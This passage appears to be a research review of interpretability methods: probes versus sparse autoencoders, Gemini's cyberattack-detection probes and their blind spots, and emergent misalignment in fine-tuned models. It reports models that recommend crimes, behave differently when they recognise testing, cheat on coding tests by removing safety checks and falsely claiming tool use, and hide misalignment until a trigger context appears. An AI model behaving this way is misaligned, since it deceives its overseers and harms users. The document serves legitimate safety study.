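Directions that detect an error can also differ from directions that control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated invented from real names perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But steering with the difference between the average activations for the two groups made the model invent more answers. Amplifying a latent for unfamiliar names by up to fifty times didn't increase refusals either, even though the latent came from a ready-made Google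 DeepMind dictionary. The triage study's lack of effect may therefore be real, even though its autoencoder was weak.

Galeone and colleagues then built a detection direction and a refusal direction, about 83 degrees apart, from the model's output vocabulary. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal gave a usable compromise. The model declined to answer 73% of new questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about more plausible inventions, while wrongly refusing 1.8% of real questions. For a simpler behaviour, adding unwanted formatting marks around structured data, a single direction both detected the marks and removed them every time. The same direction can therefore sometimes both detect and control a behaviour, but the angle between separately built directions did not predict when steering would work.

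More flexible methods have had better results. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) introduced MERA, which decides for each input whether to steer and how strongly. It uses a linear probe to predict the model's error, steers harder when the predicted error is larger, and leaves the activation alone if no confident correction is possible. They report that it corrected errors without degrading performance and outperformed existing methods on several datasets and model families. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) calls the gains notable but points out that MERA is designed mainly for supervised tasks and doesn't directly address open-ended text. MERA would therefore suit a triage assistant that only chooses between "urgent" and "routine" better than one that writes advice.

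*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also reports a benefit from careful targeting. Its method changes only selected components of the activations and scales each change to the input. On commonsense and mathematics questions, it reached an average accuracy of 83.96% with Gemma2-9B-it, compared with 79.08% with randomly selected components. However, *Steering off Course* (2025) tested other steering methods and found no improvement in many models and a decline in some.

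In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), steering LLaMA2-7B-chat more strongly for truthfulness made its answers more truthful but less informative. The equivalent in triage would be an assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor.

A hospital could instead use the probe only to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, as Basu and colleagues suggest. Liu tested a similar use of a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct. Its AUROC on new questions was only 0.610, but withholding the 40% of answers it rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. A clinician would still have to answer the withheld questions.

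## Sparse autoencoders and linear probes at Google DeepMind

Interpretability methods have a better record at flagging doubtful cases than at changing a model's answers. Linear probes work best for this, although researchers had put the most effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team then gave SAE research lower priority. Less than a year later, it described probes that had helped Google monitor Gemini, its main language model.

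### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but had no list of a model's true features to check them against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a task whose definition does not mention interpretability. In a progress report on the forum LessWrong, they reasoned that if SAEs were going to be important, SAEs should already be useful for something, or at least perform nearly as well as simpler methods.

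The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. These prompts counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, to some of the harmful requests. They made others harmless by asking the model only to count the words in them. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not occur in training.

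The linear probe used the whole activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, while the SAE probes used only the best 1 to 50 latents. Smith and colleagues expected these sparse probes to do worse on familiar prompts but better on unfamiliar ones. They assumed harmful intent consists of a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have latents for them. A probe limited to those latents could learn few accidental quirks of the training data.

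Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse, though it came close in some cases. With five or more latents, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

One possible explanation for the SAE probes' worse performance was that the team's public SAEs, Gemma Scope, were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations improved the SAE probes considerably, but not enough to match the linear probe. Imperfect reconstruction accounts for a small part of the gap, since a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did slightly worse than one trained on the originals. The cause of the rest is uncertain. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe assembles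 one from many small pieces, or the model may represent the concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

SAEs did help clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed such formatting differences before training the final probes. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' contribution.

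### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. Two members of the DeepMind team took part, so the check was not fully independent.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary classification methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing the method on test data would have favoured SAEs, because there are many dictionaries to try and some would do well by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks,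 and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

They also tried four harder conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents might help: few training examples (as few as two), very unequal classes, wrong labels (up to half of them), and test prompts that differed from the training prompts. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions.

One latent recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. An engineer who read the latent's automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no warning of this.

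An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the values at the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that could use the whole prompt, so more than half of the SAE probes' wins had depended on a weak baseline.

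The researchers also had some success with SAEs on a well-known grammar dataset. One latent responded to ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels, and in many of these cases the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. An ordinary probe could also find such mistakes, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

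### Detecting a concept and writing about it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on steering as well as detection. Its 500 concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and each had 144 generated training texts, half with the concept and half without. The supervised methods learned from these texts, but the SAE didn't need them because it already had a latent whose description matched the concept.

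For steering, the task was to make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (a), relevance to the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores nothing. The averages over two Gemma models, with two layers in each, were:

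| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best variant | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
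| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAE scored poorly at detection largely because of the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the latent, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But an engineer with those texts could instead train a linear probe, or count words and do about as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to refer to particular words and miss more abstract ideas. This makes the test a poor guide to concepts that the wording doesn't reveal.

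Better descriptions may not help with steering, because the latents chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than the original ones. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, which fits Galeone and colleagues' finding that the direction that detects a behaviour may not control it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, was much better than the other steering vectors. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger one, where prompting itself worked better.

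### The case for keeping SAEs

The DeepMind team based its decision on more than the harmful-intent test. One member explained in the discussion below the report that several other attempts had failed, including one to make a model forget selected knowledge, and that the few successes were rather contrived. The team still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures, and OpenAI used them this way when it traced misaligned answers to internal features.

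A linear probe is trained to find only what someone has thought to label, and nobody had thought to label question marks. The best argument for SAEs is that they can find such unexpected features, but ordinary probes can sometimes do this too. Kantamneni and colleagues also exposed a shortcut in their data by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at what it responded to most strongly. An SAE can separate several such shortcuts, whereas the probe mixes them into one score.

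Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was a poor test of SAEs. He thought that even a perfect SAE might not lead to better probes, because classifiers that rely on a few concepts may not generalise better. He also regarded a linear probe used only to classify as an ordinary baseline, so its success would count against the need for interpretability in general, not just SAEs.

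Marks considers it fairer to let people read the latents and remove those that should not matter. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the original result less impressive.

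He expects the greatest benefit when no available data can distinguish between two explanations. For example, a model may give the answer it considers correct, or the answer it expects its user to consider correct. If the two answers always coincide in the training data, a probe can't learn the difference, but someone who can read the model's latents might see it. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

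Another objection is that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the labellers'. A probe trained on the labels would then outperform a latent that captured the model's concept, even if the latent were a better guide to the model's behaviour. The commenter who raised this suggested testing whether SAEs can predict when a model will refuse, which would be more relevant to debugging.

Newer SAE designs have corrected some individual faults. Smith and colleagues cite Matryoshka SAEs, which seem to have substantially reduced absorption, and they addressed another fault themselves. Some latents are active on more than 10% of all tokens and often make no sense to people. The usual penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens costs the same as fifty that are each active on 1%. The team changed the penalty to

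λ × [ω₁(1 + ω₁/ω₀) + ω₂(1 + ω₂/ω₀) + …]

where ωᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active. With ω₀ at 0.1, the fifty rare latents together cost 0.55λ and the single frequent one costs 3λ. This removed most of the very frequent latents at a small cost in reconstruction. But the team couldn't tell whether it had fixed a fault or had broken up genuine features that happen to be common.

It is also unclear whether such improvements make SAEs better detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

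### Why short training prompts were not enough for Gemini

The probes for Gemini had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than one ten-thousandth that of a language-model classifier.

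Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The main training set contained 3,175 examples, and its attack requests were under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded a request with large amounts of ordinary code or combined the two. They could also train a probe directly on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips.

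The trouble lies in pooling, the step that combines the scores of all tokens into one score for the prompt. The simplest probe takes the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 5. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

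An attention probe learns a weight aⱼ for each token and computes a weighted average:

score = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_n s_n) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)

This helps, but not enough. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens make up 99% of the total weight when there are 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 10% when there are 900,000.

Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores too high, and such errors occur independently, the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

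Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. Their probe moves a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. Text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the score, and a single odd token usually matters less than it would if the probe took the maximum directly. They also tested about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the better ones. The resulting designs also rely on maximum scores.

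| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
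| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

Plain linear probes beat SAEs in the earlier tests, but a linear probe that averages its scores is almost useless here. The better probes also pass each activation through a small neural network first, so they are not linear.

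Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their window probe outperformed all the language models, but they report a weighted error of 2.50% for that variant, higher than Flash's and Pro's. A fairer conclusion is that the best probes come close to classifiers that need much more compute. The differences among these probes are too small to show which is best.

The weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks, also doesn't show some large differences between the probe and Flash. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, about the same as Flash. But it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. When a language model had rewritten requests to disguise their purpose, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against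 attackers who adapt to the defence.

The new designs also did well outside cybersecurity. On twelve of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the best designs reached a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the earlier linear baseline. This test didn't include SAEs, but anyone who retests them can now compare them with a stronger baseline.

### Cascades and rare attacks

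A cascade uses the probe, which takes little compute, for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to the language model for a decision.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a cascade that passed 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade with about one-fiftieth of Flash's running cost did better than Flash. This can happen because the probe and Flash make different mistakes, so sending more prompts to Flash eventually increases the error. The improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data. They report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in Gemini to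 guard against cyberattacks.

False alarms deserve so much weight because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. A service that blocked users at the first flag would block about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests for half of its flags to be correct.

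A second check makes the flags much more reliable. If a language model with the same error rates reviewed every flag, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because legitimate questions about security are difficult for both. On short examples of such questions, the selected probe raised false alarms for 7% and Flash for 14%.

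### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, had already moved away from hoping to fully reverse-engineer models when he spoke to podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. He thought identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would be useful if other safety techniques filled the gaps. In December 2025, the team made this its official direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

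The Google DeepMind team now tries to tie each project to a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. It believes it lost time in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned much more from tests such as harmful-intent detection. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

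*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its leading example from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda points out that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The researchers learned that their test results were misleading without needing a complete account of the model.

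In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully. One reason he gives for pursuing this goal is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A probe that flags invented refund rules, for example, wouldn't show the airline's engineers whether the same cause affects answers about baggage.

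Some critics object to how the pragmatic approach selects research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability requires the extra work of looking inside the model but has to compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, even if they explain little. Another critic, in the discussion of DeepMind's post, defended curiosity-driven research much as David Bau does, with Newton and Darwin as examples. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and concedes that it might succeed with more time and investment.

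The SAE results can't settle this dispute, because a classifier can perform best on a detection test without explaining anything. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to help, vague and approximate interpretability should help now. If he is right, repeated failures against simple baselines are a bad sign for the ambitious programme too. Those failures would matter less if interpretability helped only once researchers understood a model almost completely, but then a team with a faulty model today would gain little by waiting.

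## Tracing misaligned answers to internal features at OpenAI

SAEs did poorly against simple baselines at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's researchers found one useful in 2025 when they investigated emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a chat model on bad answers about one subject can make it malicious on others. Betley and colleagues discovered and named this effect after training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

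How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model may have learned what kind of assistant would supply such code without a warning.

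### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the fault by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The researchers measured the effect by asking each model 44 questions and using a second model to count the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

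They then looked for the cause by model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two related models. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training. For each latent i, they calculated

Δᵢ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

over all tokens of the test questions, and ranked the latents by this difference. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

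The strongest of the ten latents was only tenth in the ranking. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, in ordinary web text, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules in chats. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

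Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, and their effects differed. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors.

These results suggest how training on one subject could affect a model's answers on others. A model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice favors any change that makes bad advice more likely, including strengthening a character who would give it. That character's other habits then appear in answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in a reasoning model, o3-mini, which they trained by rewarding wrong answers. The reasoning text it produced before answering sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona".

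Fine-tuning also weakened some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. The latent that fell most is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and in web text it responds to practical explanations. Adding it back reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that helped in this way did not make the healthy model very malicious when subtracted from it. Losing the assistant's usual manner may therefore make misalignment easier without causing it.

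### Estimating a latent's effect from one model

A large change in a latent's activation is weak evidence that the latent causes misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on health advice may also strengthen latents for medical vocabulary or short sentences, and these could rank above the latent responsible for malice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between a latent's rank by activation change and its effect under steering in any of four open models. Model diffing also requires an almost identical model without the fault, which a team may not have.

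Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate each latent's effect from the faulty model alone. They start with a prompt and a bad answer the model gave. Let L be the log-loss of that answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. If a latent helped cause the answer, removing it should raise L. Removing a latent here means setting the activation's component along the latent's direction to that component's average over many other prompts.

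Testing two million latents this way would take two million runs for each prompt. Attribution approximates all the results from the gradient of L:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation, d is the latent's direction and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. The first factor, g·d, measures how much the loss changes when the activation's component along d increases slightly. The second factor measures how far that component is above its average.

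Suppose the gradient along a latent is −0.2 and its excess activation is 3. Each unit of the latent lowers the loss by about 0.2, so removing three units should raise it by about 0.6. If L is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, the answer would become about 45% less likely, because e^(−0.6) is 0.55. A latent with an excess of 10 and a gradient of zero gets an attribution of zero, however much fine-tuning has strengthened it. A latent with a steep gradient but no excess also gets zero, because it was not active enough to promote the answer.

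The formula resembles the gradient-times-input score used in many saliency maps, but the same latent recurs across tokens and prompts, so averaging can remove much of the noise.

Some latents make any fluent answer more likely. To cancel their effect, Dupré la Tour and Mossing subtract the attribution for a good answer that the model gave to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, the excess activation is too, and only the gradients differ. If the gradient for the good answer is +0.1, its attribution is −0.3, and the difference is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. They average these differences over many pairs of answers.

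The approximation fails if the gradient changes much between the latent's current value and its average. Suppose raising a latent from 0 to 2 lowers the loss steeply, but raising it further has no effect. At 3, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although removing the latent would raise the loss. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Even an exact calculation could miss redundant latents, as with ablation. Attribution also requires a behaviour that someone has already noticed, and prompts on which the model shows it only some of the time.

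### Two faults and one "provocative" latent

Dupré la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two faulty models. The first had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most from those in a healthy model. They steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For both models, the latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on average, and more of them could steer the model towards or away from the fault.

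The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and the output tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering a healthy model with this "provocative" latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other tested latent did.

The two faults may therefore share a cause inside the model, but the steering results are weaker evidence for this than the attributions are. Steering with the latent produced aggressive text with violent or extreme rhetoric, which a grader would probably count as misaligned whatever caused the original fault. Dupré la Tour and Mossing compared attribution only with activation differences, so it isn't clear whether a simpler steering vector, built from the same pairs without an SAE, would have worked as well.

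### Repair by further fine-tuning

More fine-tuning repaired GPT-4o, as far as the standard test could show. Wang and colleagues took the copy they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on secure code. According to OpenAI, 30 training steps with 120 examples in total reduced its misalignment to 0%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% after 35 steps. Neither repair involved editing a latent, and a developer could have tried either without knowing that the toxic persona latent existed.

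On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on a different subject mainly stops the fault from spreading and does less to undo the original training.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem, which is that training on good examples can hide the fault without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats. Even after 10,000 chats, models could pass the standard questions and still give malicious answers to prompts that resembled the original training, such as those asking for the answer as a Python string. Mixing good and bad examples from the start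 also hid the fault. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when the instructions resembled a coding task. The good examples in these experiments were chats, and secure code, which Wang and colleagues used, might work better because it covers the context that triggers the fault.

The small number of examples may also be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and at first restored it with about 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. Retraining still seems to work in many settings. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tried 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of corrective data on the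 same model, and misalignment was low after most combinations. Results for a Llama and an OLMo model were similar.

Editing the weights directly has worked less well. Nadaf tried three such edits on Qwen2.5-14B, and none removed the model's tendency towards misalignment. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried this tendency formed again in the part of the activation space that the edit had cleared. Removing that part of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a team could lose behaviour it wanted the model to learn.

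### Early warning and behavioural tests

Wang and colleagues could detect the original fault with 44 questions and a grader, without using an SAE. They acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. The toxic persona latent distinguished all of their misaligned models from the aligned ones, but they had selected it partly for being more active in nine of those models, which makes the result less impressive.

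A stronger argument for the latent is that its activity sometimes rose before the behavioural test found misaligned answers. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent's activity had already risen substantially at 5%. This early rise may reflect a real fault that the standard questions missed, rather than a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on only 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, although they mixed the code with chats instead of secure code, so the two experiments don't match exactly.

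Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model that didn't cheat. Other behavioural tests also detected the problem, because the cheating model more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have and removed safety checks. A wider set of tests is therefore a fairer baseline for the latent than the 44 questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a set that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

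The latent can also miss problems. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some of the models gave harmful answers, but the toxic persona latent was not very active. Most of these models were also incoherent, and misalignment fell below 1% when the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. This probably wasn't emergent misalignment, but a team that monitored only the latent would not have noticed the harmful answers. The result is mildly reassuring for an airline that fine-tunes its assistant on old staff replies, a few of which misstate the refund rules, because ordinary human mistakes seem less likely than generated bad advice to make a model misaligned.

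A team using the latent as an alarm would also need to know how much its activation rises after harmless training. Arditi and Chen (2025) looked for similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. In Llama, the latents they linked to misalignment rose most after training on bad medical advice. These latents also rose surprisingly far after training on good advice, so an alarm that went off at any increase would flag both kinds of training.

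Wang and colleagues also compared activations on the training data alone, without test questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose activations had risen most, so someone who read through those 100 might suspect a problem without having seen a bad answer. They would have to sort through many irrelevant latents, though. In Vetter and colleagues' open models, most of the 200 latents that changed most had nothing to do with misalignment.

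### Persona vectors and replications in open models

Persona vectors give a similar diagnosis without an SAE. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to be evil in some runs and kind in others, then subtracted one set of average activations from the other to get a persona vector. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors, which Chen and colleagues took as an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the procedure needs only a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait, and if fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait, they can subtract its vector while the model runs.

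Finding a persona vector takes much less compute than training an SAE with millions of latents, but it misses traits nobody has thought of, such as the sarcasm found with the SAE. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods of this kind. For a trait a team can already name, a persona vector is the obvious first method to try.

The main findings about latents also hold in open models, where outsiders can check them. When Arditi and Chen disabled ten latents in one layer of each model they tested, misaligned answers became much rarer but didn't disappear. Vetter and colleagues extended the work to two Gemma models. They chose 126 latents whose descriptions suggested misalignment, and 25 could make a healthy model misaligned. Latents chosen at random from the same lists as a control almost never did. One latent made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned,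 compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model on bad advice.

Steering could also suppress the fault. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the latents that caused the most misalignment in healthy models were not always the best ones to subtract from faulty models. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest such latent failed to restore the model across subjects. So a latent that can cause a behaviour may not be what causes it in a particular faulty model.

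### Other explanations of the fault

Some researchers doubt that the model acquires a new character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Costa and Vicente suggest testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep imitating other characters as well as before. If the assistant still turned malicious, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

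Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 questions was from the bad training examples in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data received more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, a team could use these distances to choose which questions to test afterwards. The correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to twenty and reported the result from the layer that worked best.

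To test the character explanation, they instructed models without the bad training to be evil. On average, maliciousness then had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same four models). But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, the instruction and the fine-tuning gave nearly the same correlation, −0.66 and −0.65. Distance could also matter under the character explanation if the model adopts the character only in contexts that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results this way and call such characters "conditional personas".

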